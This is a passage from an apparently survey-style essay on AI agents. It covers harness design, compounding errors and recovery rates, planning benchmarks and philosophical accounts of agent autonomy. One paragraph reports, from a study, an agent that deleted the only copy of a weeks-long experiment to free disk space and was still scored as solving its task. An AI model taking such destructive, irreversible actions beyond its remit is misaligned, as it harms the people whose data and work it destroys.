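Supporters of the second view often explain this history with an argument from Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* reviews seventy years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then levelled off. General methods that could use more computation, chiefly search and learning, overtook these programs. The lesson is bitter because the losing approach drew on the researchers' expertise.

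A harness can contain the same kind of expertise. SWE-agent's 100-line viewer reflected its designers' belief about how much code a model should see at once. A programmer who writes a planning stage, a fixed division of labour among sub-agents or a rule for when to search is also deciding in advance how to do the work. If Sutton's pattern holds, training on enough runs will produce better decisions than these, and the hand-written structure will first become unnecessary and then hinder the model. The "Agent Swarm" in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) is a step in this direction, since the system decides during the run how to divide a task among parallel agents instead of following a programmer's division.

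Komesarook (2026), in *To Scaffold or Not to Scaffold*, discusses the popular form of the prediction, that models will "eat the scaffolding". His example is a financial statement with thousands of pages, where a figure on page 5 must match one on page 800. Checking this today may take several agents and elaborate bookkeeping. A model with a large enough context window could read the whole document and compare the figures directly, without the bookkeeping.

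Komesarook expects other parts to remain no matter how much models improve. An agent negotiating a deal has to wait for the other side to respond, because the information it needs does not exist until then. Companies will want records, approvals and ways to reverse an action, however capable the model is. A database rule that prevents inconsistencies is also cheaper than a model that looks for them.

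This limit on the argument is sensible because Sutton's lesson applies to knowledge of how to solve a problem, and a shell contains very little of that. A shell gives the model access to the machine and lets it choose the commands, which is why mini-SWE-agent can do without everything else. The lesson therefore favours a thin harness rather than none. It also concerns the long run, so a developer who has to use a particular model this year may still gain a good deal from a better harness, as Yang and colleagues did in 2024.

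The argument also depends on having feedback for the model to learn from. Tests can easily score a bug fix, but not a research plan or a difficult letter. For such tasks, K2's developers had the model rank its own answers against rubrics, which is less reliable than using a test suite. Hand-written structure may last longest in tasks where nobody can quickly tell whether a run went well.

### Whether the model is still an existing part

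If agents now work because models are trained inside the loop, the first view's best example is weaker. The model was an existing component for Steinberger, who only paid to use it. PaLM was an existing component in a stronger sense in the ReAct experiments of 2022, because nobody had trained it for the loop in which Yao and colleagues used it.

Recent models do not meet the stronger standard. Moonshot trained K3 in a harness made of interchangeable modules that could reproduce Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and others, and codepointer reports that training and evaluation together used more than 51 million isolated test machines. The loop came first, and the developers made the model to fit it. Someone who puts K3 into a loop is combining existing components, but Moonshot had already run K3 as part of an agent millions of times.

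Even so, composition matters because reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. Yu and colleagues used groups of eight runs. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, only about 8% of such groups contain a success, and the agent learns nothing from the rest. At a 10% success rate, about 57% of groups contain one. An assembled agent must therefore succeed occasionally before this kind of training can improve it. Developers can supply the first successes by fine-tuning on a stronger model's runs, as Yu and colleagues did, but an agent using the stronger model must first have succeeded.

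Their results fit this account. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters on everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating a helpdesk ticket, and tested it three times on each task in the ClawEval benchmark. Reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks it completed on all three attempts from 21.7% to 31.7%. The share it completed at least once rose much less, from 52.1% to 55.9%. Training mostly made the agent more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do. Its recovery from errors also improved but remained its weakest skill.

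### When training and harness are designed together

Yu and colleagues also tested how replaceable the harness is. They ran the same model in OpenClaw, in Codex, and in ZeroClaw, a lightweight relative of OpenClaw. They then trained one copy in ZeroClaw alone and another in all three harnesses. The table gives the success rate on a single attempt.

| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
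| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| In ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| In all three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Skill learned in ZeroClaw carried over only partly to the other two harnesses. The gain was 13.5 points in ZeroClaw, 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. When training included Codex, the gain there was 20.3 points. This model's performance therefore depended substantially on the harness. Part of the difference arose because OpenClaw and Codex do not easily accept new tools, so the researchers had to describe the benchmark's tools in text files. A larger model with more varied training may depend less on any one harness, as K3's nearly equal scores on DeepSWE suggest.

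However, Moonshot trained K3 with all its earlier reasoning kept in the context, and Kimi warns that the model's output may become "highly unstable" if a harness leaves that reasoning out. A developer can replace the harness with a hundred lines of code, provided the code also keeps the earlier reasoning in the context.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a method that revises the harness while reinforcement learning changes the model. The method keeps a revision only if it raises the pass rate or a second measure of training progress without lowering the other. With a 9-billion-parameter model, it beat ordinary GRPO by 9.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 6.4 on SWE-bench Pro. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues suspect that large companies do something similar, though they say their data cannot show it. For instance, they think Anthropic may train Claude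 inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude.

When a model and its harness are designed together, it is doubtful that credit for the agent's ability can be divided between them. In the results of Yu and colleagues, the untrained model in Codex solves 12.2% of tasks. Moving it to ZeroClaw raises this to 32.5%, as does keeping it in Codex and training it in all three harnesses. Training it and moving it to ZeroClaw gives 48.5%. Whichever change comes first therefore adds 20.3 points, and the second adds 16.0. If the model starts in OpenClaw instead, training adds 9.5 points before the move to ZeroClaw and 16.0 after it. Each figure measures the effect of one change from a particular starting point, not the model's share of the ability.

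## The view that errors accumulate and rule out long autonomy

People who hold the third view argue that if every step carries some risk of a mistake, a long enough task becomes almost impossible to complete. This argument doesn't depend on whether an agent's ability comes from its model or its harness. The best-known version is in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture Yann LeCun gave at Harvard in 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist.

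LeCun considers a model that produces its answer one token at a time. Let *e* be the probability that any token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as *n* grows. He concludes that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In posts on X, copied on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepts that training can reduce *e* but says it cannot eliminate the problem. He was still presenting the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

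The same calculation applies to an agent's steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the task requires all of them, then a task with *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99, an agent completes 37% of tasks with 100 steps and about one in 23,000 tasks with 1,000 steps.

LeCun's proposed redesign is also an assembly of modules, for perception, memory, prediction and action. The central module, a "world model", learns how the world works and predicts the results of possible actions, so that the system can search for a good sequence before acting. He therefore objects to the existing set of components, which he thinks lacks an essential one.

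### What the calculation assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

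The calculation is hard to reconcile with everyday experience when it is applied to single tokens. At an error rate of 1% per token, a model would get a 1,000-token program right about once in 23,000 attempts, yet models routinely write working programs of that length. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) suggests that most of the risk of error lies in a few "key tokens", while grammar and context almost determine the rest. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1% each and the other tokens are nearly always right, the whole answer is correct about 82% of the time. This explanation applies less well to agents, because a step is a larger unit than a token and longer tasks usually contain more real decisions.

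The formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

For a success rate of 50%, *H* is 69 steps when *p* is 0.99, 693 when it is 0.999 and 6,931 when it is 0.9999. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the length of task the agent can complete by ten, even though the change looks negligible on a test of single steps. The formula therefore gives the accuracy required for each task length rather than a fixed limit on length.

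### Adding repair

In the failing test in the first section, the model used a wrong file path, received an error message and then used the right one. Under *p*ⁿ, that run counts as a failure. To correct for this, let *r* now stand for the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs. The failure rate per step becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), and the probability of completing *n* steps is

(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

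The table shows the effect of repair when *p* is 0.99.

| Share repaired (*r*) | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% | 138 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Repairing 90% of errors has the same effect as making 90% fewer of them. In this version every unrepaired error is fatal, so the chance of success still falls exponentially with task length, though more slowly.

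Miranda proposes testing a more forgiving model, in which an agent that has gone off track has a chance of getting back at every later step. If it leaves the track with probability *a* and returns with probability *b*, the probability that it is on track after *n* steps is

*b*/(*a* + *b*) + [*a*/(*a* + *b*)](1 − *a* − *b*)ⁿ.

With *a* = 1% and *b* = 9%, this settles at 90%, however long the task is. But an agent that deletes the only copy of a file cannot recover it. Irreversible errors like this bring back the exponential decline, and the more often they occur, the faster it is.

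Both sides can accept this algebra. They disagree about the size of *r* and whether errors are independent, in particular whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

### The argument that models cannot check their own plans

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, has given the most developed reasons for expecting *r* to be low. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models by themselves can neither produce sound plans nor verify them. Here, a plan is a sequence of actions leading from a given starting state to a goal, and it is valid only if every action is possible when it is taken. In their tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid.

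Some researchers think language models retrieve something resembling a plan from their training data rather than working one out. Their main evidence comes from Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 34% of the problems when they were described in ordinary words. It solved 4% when the researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects with misleading ones, a change that makes no difference to a conventional planning program.

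Kambhampati and colleagues tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours, and found it as bad at recognising correct solutions as at finding them. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and replaced it with a wrong one. The researchers add that many apparent successes come from tasks in which the steps hardly interfere with one another, or in which a simulator or a person does the checking.

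Kambhampati and his colleagues propose using the model as a source of ideas. In an "LLM-Modulo" system, the model proposes a plan, external verifiers test it, and their criticisms go back to the model until a plan passes. The verifiers guarantee that any accepted plan is valid, but the system finds a valid plan only if the model eventually proposes one. Kambhampati thus accepts composition, but thinks it works only when the parts include a sound verifier, which somebody has to build.

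*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, confirms that self-correction without outside feedback is still unreliable. It also describes an "Error Depth Hypothesis" that stronger models make fewer errors, but deeper ones that are harder for them to correct. If so, the chance of getting a step right, *p*, would rise while the chance of correcting an error, *r*, fell. An agent that improved from *p* = 0.99 to 0.999 while its *r* dropped from 0.9 to 0.5 would halve its rate of uncorrected errors. If *r* had stayed at 0.9, that rate would have fallen to a tenth.

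### How reasoning models changed the planning results

Soon after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, Kambhampati's group tested it. o1 was an early "reasoning model", trained to write out long intermediate working before it answers. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings as names. Earlier models had solved almost none of the renamed problems.

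On 110 larger problems that required at least 20 steps, o1 solved 23.6%, mostly those needing fewer steps. Given 100 problems with no solution, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and produced a complete but necessarily wrong plan for 54. A conventional planner solved every problem in the standard test sets in about a tenth of a second, while o1 took 40 seconds or more on average.

Results from newer models contradict most of this account. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new and much harder problems modelled on a 2023 planning competition. The models had no tools, and a validation program checked every plan.

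| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, which may have helped it. But in the four types of problem that it never recognised, it lost only seven solutions when the names changed, so retrieval cannot explain most of its success. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. With *p* = 0.99 and no repair, a plan that long would have about a one in 35 million chance of being valid. GPT-5's per-step accuracy on that problem must have been far above 99%, although a single plan can't establish its average accuracy.

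Progress has been uneven across models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash alone averaged 97% on four sets of problems from PlanBench, the benchmark that Kambhampati's group created. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than inside a formal planning system, where it solved every problem in three of the four sets.

Language models can therefore now plan, though they still offer no guarantee of a correct plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and Corrêa and colleagues needed the validation program to identify the failures. They also note that the models use far more computation than a planner running on one processor.

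### When the plan is supplied

An agent with a perfect plan can still make mistakes in carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues designed a task to measure only execution. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn (one exchange with the model), they supplied one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary as the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

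With one word per turn and no intermediate reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added them, and the difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

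Accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the conversation history at a chosen rate and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect, so length alone had little effect on them, although smaller models did get worse. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning". A model learns to produce likely continuations of text, so it tends to continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

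This is direct evidence against independence. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the effect cannot be a result of some runs being harder than others. The result also fits a stronger form of LeCun's argument, which appears in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*. According to this argument, the text after a mistake no longer resembles anything in the training data, so there is no reason to expect the model to continue it correctly.

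Reinforcement learning on a model's own runs, described in the last section, supplies some of the missing examples. Sinha and colleagues found that prompting a model to reason step by step did not stop self-conditioning. However, Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest two possible causes. The training rewards success rather than likely continuations, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. If the second cause matters, the result may not apply to models such as Kimi K3, which need their earlier reasoning kept in the context.

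Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 could handle up to 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and any one of them made the answer wrong, GPT-5's figure would imply about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude's about one in 1,900. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

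Telling the models to recheck their earlier totals was much less effective. It helped some Gemma models at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, because they often failed at the check itself, sometimes through arithmetic errors. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better, though this is possible only because the latest total contains everything needed for the next step. An agent fixing a bug, by contrast, may need something it read fifty steps earlier.

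Adding numbers is also far simpler than most agents' work, because each step has one right answer and the environment gives no feedback. Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other researchers' records of failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a simulated shop and 48% on the household tasks of ALFWorld. These are rough estimates, since deciding whether a step was correct takes judgement.

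### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A long conversation can go wrong even when the task itself doesn't require many steps. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving word problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and that some of them melt.

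All 15 models did worse when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once, by 39% on average. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the change in wording accounted for little of the drop. The models' best attempts became only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. They tended to guess at missing details, offer a complete answer too early and then stick to it. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those in between.

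Splitting the instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem, which *p*ⁿ would not predict. The reasoning models OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models. Repeating the entire instruction at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% when it received everything at the start. After the repetition it had all the information, so the remaining loss must have come from the earlier conversation in its context, including its own wrong answers.

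Later work disputes the diagnosis. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misread what the user wants rather than lose ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models have the problem, but that training can largely remove it from small ones. They taught each model to handle instructions given in pieces, using its own behaviour with the complete instruction as a guide. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance. That supports Liu and colleagues, because the method needed no stronger model as a teacher. These figures don't transfer directly to agents, which usually have the full request from the start and learn the rest from tools, but an early wrong assumption could mislead an agent in the same way.

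### How often agents recover

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring *r*. They identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. The agents repaired 725 of the errors (52%) without help, typically in two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, agents repaired 45.6% of errors with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% with the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. For an agent that errs on 1% of its steps, this improvement would raise the task length at which it succeeds half the time from about 127 steps to about 203. Both models are now old, but even the better figure is far below 90%.

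Repairing only some errors did little good. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired only some, and 21% of those in which they repaired none. This supports the assumption that one unrepaired error is often enough to make a task fail.

Errors also cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents using several families of models, with people labelling which steps were wrong. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In tasks done through a computer terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

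Because errors cluster, an agent's chance of a flawless run is higher than *p*ⁿ, but its prospects are much worse once it has made a mistake. At the software engineering rates, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, about 25% of 28-step runs (the average length) would contain none. With the observed clustering, about 43% would.

These records cannot show how far one error causes the next. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) notes that a difficult task can both produce more errors and have a lower success rate. It finds that even advanced commercial models succeed less often when their context contains failed actions, and proposes training agents to avoid such failures. Sinha and colleagues demonstrated a causal effect by inserting errors, but only on a simple task, and not in the models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering.

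Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended heavily on their environment. After a first mistake, agents in Rahman and colleagues' study still solved 72% of the software engineering tasks but only 19% of the terminal tasks. Failing tests and error messages exposed the software agents' mistakes. These agents were not better at noticing errors themselves, and their own reasoning overlooked 76% of them. The two kinds of task differ in other ways too, so feedback may not account for the whole gap. Still, when nothing visibly broke, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. This strongly supports Kambhampati's emphasis on external verifiers. It also means that *r* depends on both the agent and its environment, so a model may have a high *r* in a project with good tests and a low one elsewhere.

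For some errors, *r* is zero. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. It then finished its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

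## The view that composed agents are not autonomous in a new sense

People who hold the fourth view regard everything a composed agent does as automation, however impressive and even if it makes no mistakes, because a person chooses the goal, connects the tools, grants the permissions and arranges for the program to start. For example, the agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment did so to make room for a task that a person had assigned.

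The strongest case for this view is a dilemma. If "autonomous" means only that a system works without a person steering it, then thermostats were autonomous long before language-model agents. If it means that a system has purposes of its own, then these agents are not autonomous at all. The first section required an autonomous system to choose steps that nobody wrote down in advance. That requirement excludes thermostats, but chess programs have met it for decades. An opponent of this view therefore needs a sense of "autonomous" that language-model agents satisfy and earlier software does not.

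### What separates an agent from a program

Researchers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when "software agent" became a fashionable term. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared about ten definitions and proposed their own. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and so affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. A thermostat does qualify because it measures the temperature of a room it has heated, an odd result that Franklin and Graesser accepted. They also counted goals "designed in" by someone else as part of an agent's own agenda, so a delegated goal does not disqualify a system.

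Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, distinguished a weak notion of agency from a strong one. The weak notion has four parts: autonomy (working without direct intervention, with some control over one's actions and internal state), social ability, reactivity to changes in the environment, and "pro-activeness", or taking the initiative to pursue a goal. The strong notion adds concepts that people normally apply to one another, such as belief and intention.

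It is hard to say when those concepts apply to a machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer is the "intentional stance", predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires we attribute to it. Wooldridge and Jennings point out that we can do this with almost anything. For example, we could call a light switch a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is consistent but useless, because the mechanical explanation is simpler. They conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance.

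The table applies these criteria to a thermostat, a nightly backup script and the agent that fixed the failing test in the first section.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Backup script | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its actions affect what it senses later | Yes | Not normally | Yes |
| It keeps running over time | Yes | No | Only during a run |
| It works without direct intervention | Yes | Yes | Yes, during a run |
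| It communicates with people or other agents | No | No | Yes |
| It responds to changes as they happen | Yes | No | Yes, during a run |
| It takes the initiative towards a goal | No | No | Yes, within its task |
| Its simplest description attributes beliefs and goals | No | No | Yes |

The last row is a matter of judgement, but "it read the file to find the faulty comparison" explains the tool call far more usefully than a list of the billions of multiplications that produced it. The script needs no such explanation, because its source code is short and specifies what will happen.

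The language-model agent does best of the three, but earlier software could also do well. Franklin and Graesser's own example was Sumpy, a program that wandered through a computer's file system, compressed and backed up files, and went to sleep when the machine was busy. Even the intentional stance was useful for older programs. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* repeats Dennett's example of a chess program, whose moves are sometimes easiest to understand by attributing to it the goal of capturing the opponent's queen.

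### Agency as a matter of degree

A yes-or-no definition puts Sumpy in the same class as an agent that can rewrite a program or arrange a trip. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) therefore recommends thinking of agency as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree. Dung proposes five: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, by which he means acting for reasons.

In this scheme, a system is minimally autonomous if it can start its own behaviour. Animals can, as can computer-controlled video game characters that keep acting without prompts. ChatGPT cannot, because it acts only when prompted. A highly autonomous system must also learn enough to develop goals that its designer did not intentionally give it. Dung's example is a cat, which acquires new preferences over its life.

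Efficacy, the ability to affect the world without someone else's mediation, is separate from autonomy. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, scores low on efficacy but high on everything else. A language model without tools has no efficacy in this sense, and connecting it to a shell immediately gives it some. Adding a timer plausibly makes the system minimally autonomous as well, if video-game characters are, but neither addition makes it highly autonomous.

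In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate four systems on four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity rises with the number of subgoals a system can balance and put in order, and generality rises with the range of tasks it can do.

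| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude with tools was no more autonomous than AlphaGo and less autonomous than the car. It stood out for pursuing complex goals in many fields, while the car could only drive. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the same model can have a very different profile in another environment or with other tools, though they compare Claude with ChatGPT, which are different models. These judgements are about older systems, and current agents would probably score higher.

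None of the four reached the top level of goal complexity, at which a system generates its own goals without limit and interprets underspecified objectives. These two abilities are very different. Agents now often act on vague requests, but a system that works out what a user meant by "sort out my inbox" is still pursuing the user's goal rather than one it generated itself.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names five levels after the user's role and illustrates them with one agent, whose model, tools and computer stay the same at every level. In the example, the user asks the agent about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

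1. **Operator:** the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports when asked.
2. **Collaborator:** they divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. **Consultant:** the agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's preferences and expertise.
4. **Approver:** the agent stops only when it needs something like a password or permission for a consequential action.
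5. **Observer:** the agent delivers a finished report, and the user's only control is an emergency off-switch.

A developer can make an agent more autonomous in this sense by removing an approval prompt, without changing anything else about it. Auto-GPT's "continuous mode" did that in 2023, and the agent still got stuck repeating the same steps. This favours the fourth view, because a system that becomes more autonomous through a change of settings has hardly become a new kind of thing. Scales of this sort are also older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts Feng and colleagues' levels, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment.

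The test that Feng and colleagues propose, however, measures how much help an agent needs. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then allows more and more help until the agent reaches a required success rate. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to reach that rate. Changing a setting cannot improve this result. Auto-GPT in continuous mode would have been near the observer level by design but much lower on the test. Defenders of composition think better models have closed the gap between those two ratings.

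### Whether an agent has to have learned

Dung requires highly autonomous systems to learn, and Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, requires any agent to have learned. The system must have learned to choose its outputs partly for their effect on its later inputs, and therefore on its performance over a whole episode. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. A thermostat does not meet this condition because it has learned nothing. An image classifier has learned, but its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A language model trained only to predict text fails for the same reason.

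Systems trained by reinforcement learning pass. Butlin's main example is Q-learning, in which the system keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in proportion to

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ the new state, *a*′ the best action there, and *γ* a discount on later rewards.

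Suppose that reading a file earns no reward but makes possible an edit that earns 1 and ends the task. Let all estimates start at 0, with *γ* = 0.9 and each adjustment equal to half the error. The first success raises the value of the edit to 0.5. The next time the system reads the file, the error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the value of reading rises to 0.225, solely because reading leads to the edit.

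Butlin also accepts simpler methods that credit each action with the total reward that follows it. The training on whole runs described two sections ago is close to this, since every action in a successful run receives credit when the tests pass. By his criterion, a model trained this way should be an agent, and should remain one after its developers freeze its weights. A model that had only learned to imitate such runs would not be an agent, even if it behaved identically. Many people will find that hard to accept, because the models' different histories don't affect what they go on to do.

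If Butlin is right, a principled boundary separates a thermostat from a recent coding agent. But language-model agents were not the first software on the agent side of it, since his own example of such a system is DQN, which learned to play Atari games in the 2010s.

### The argument that language agents have beliefs and desires

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask whether some existing AI systems can be well or badly off. They claim that, according to most leading theories of mind, language agents have beliefs and desires, which bears directly on whether an agent's goals are its own. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the argument theory by theory, with Park and colleagues' simulated townspeople as the main example.

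On one theory, a belief is a meaningful internal sentence that influences behaviour in the right way. The townspeople's memory streams consist of English sentences, and these affect what the characters do. Another theory identifies beliefs and desires with dispositions to act and reason, which the characters also seem to have. Interpretationists such as Dennett attribute beliefs and desires to a system wherever doing so makes sense of its behaviour as rational. Functionalists look for states that play the causal roles everyday psychology gives to beliefs and desires. Someone who denies that language agents have beliefs and desires must therefore defend a further condition.

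Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use a "Reality Requirement" to answer the worry that a puppet would qualify too. Under this requirement, a thing has no mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about each thing it does explain all its behaviour. A puppeteer's intentions explain every movement of a puppet. Steinberger, by contrast, had no beliefs about how his assistant would convert a voice message, because he didn't know that it could. This is a good reply to the claim that delegation settles the matter, because the user's goal explains why the agent is working at all but not why it took a particular step.

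In a 2024 reply, Butlin concedes that the townspeople are agents but denies that their goals are desires. He uses Warren Quinn's example of "Radioman", who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees but finds nothing good about doing so. Radioman's urge combines with his beliefs to produce action, as a desire would, yet it gives him no reason to turn on a radio. Butlin concludes that a genuine desire must also play a part in practical reasoning and come from a process that tends to make the system's desires fit together. Human desires change when they conflict or repeatedly go unsatisfied. The researchers fixed the townspeople's goals, and the "reflections" worked only on memories, not on goals.

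These conditions may be necessary for desire, or only typical of it in humans. Whether the model meets the first condition is an empirical question, since training may have taught it to reason from goals to actions or only to imitate text by people who do. Its outputs alone may not show which.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, raise a different objection. Language-model agents inherit the unpredictability of their models, so they may not sustain coherent goals in changing circumstances, as developers tend to assume they can. The objection applies most to theories that rely on dispositions or rational interpretation. If an agent abandons a goal because the user stated it in several messages instead of one, it is harder to say that the agent had a stable disposition to pursue that goal. Better training can make agents more consistent, which weakens the objection.

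Whether these agents have desires would not settle whether they are autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beings incapable of intentional action may still be genuine agents. A soldier following orders has many desires but very little autonomy.

### Three meanings of "new"

Some of the disagreement is about the word "new", which can mean that the assembled system has a property none of its parts has, that it has more of a property earlier systems already had, or that it is a different kind of system.

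Composition routinely produces new things, in the sense that the whole has a property that no part has. A bicycle can carry a rider, although no wheel or chain can. Franklin and Graesser note that the subroutines of an agent need not be agents. The complaint that OpenClaw is "just glue" is therefore irrelevant to whether it is new in this sense.

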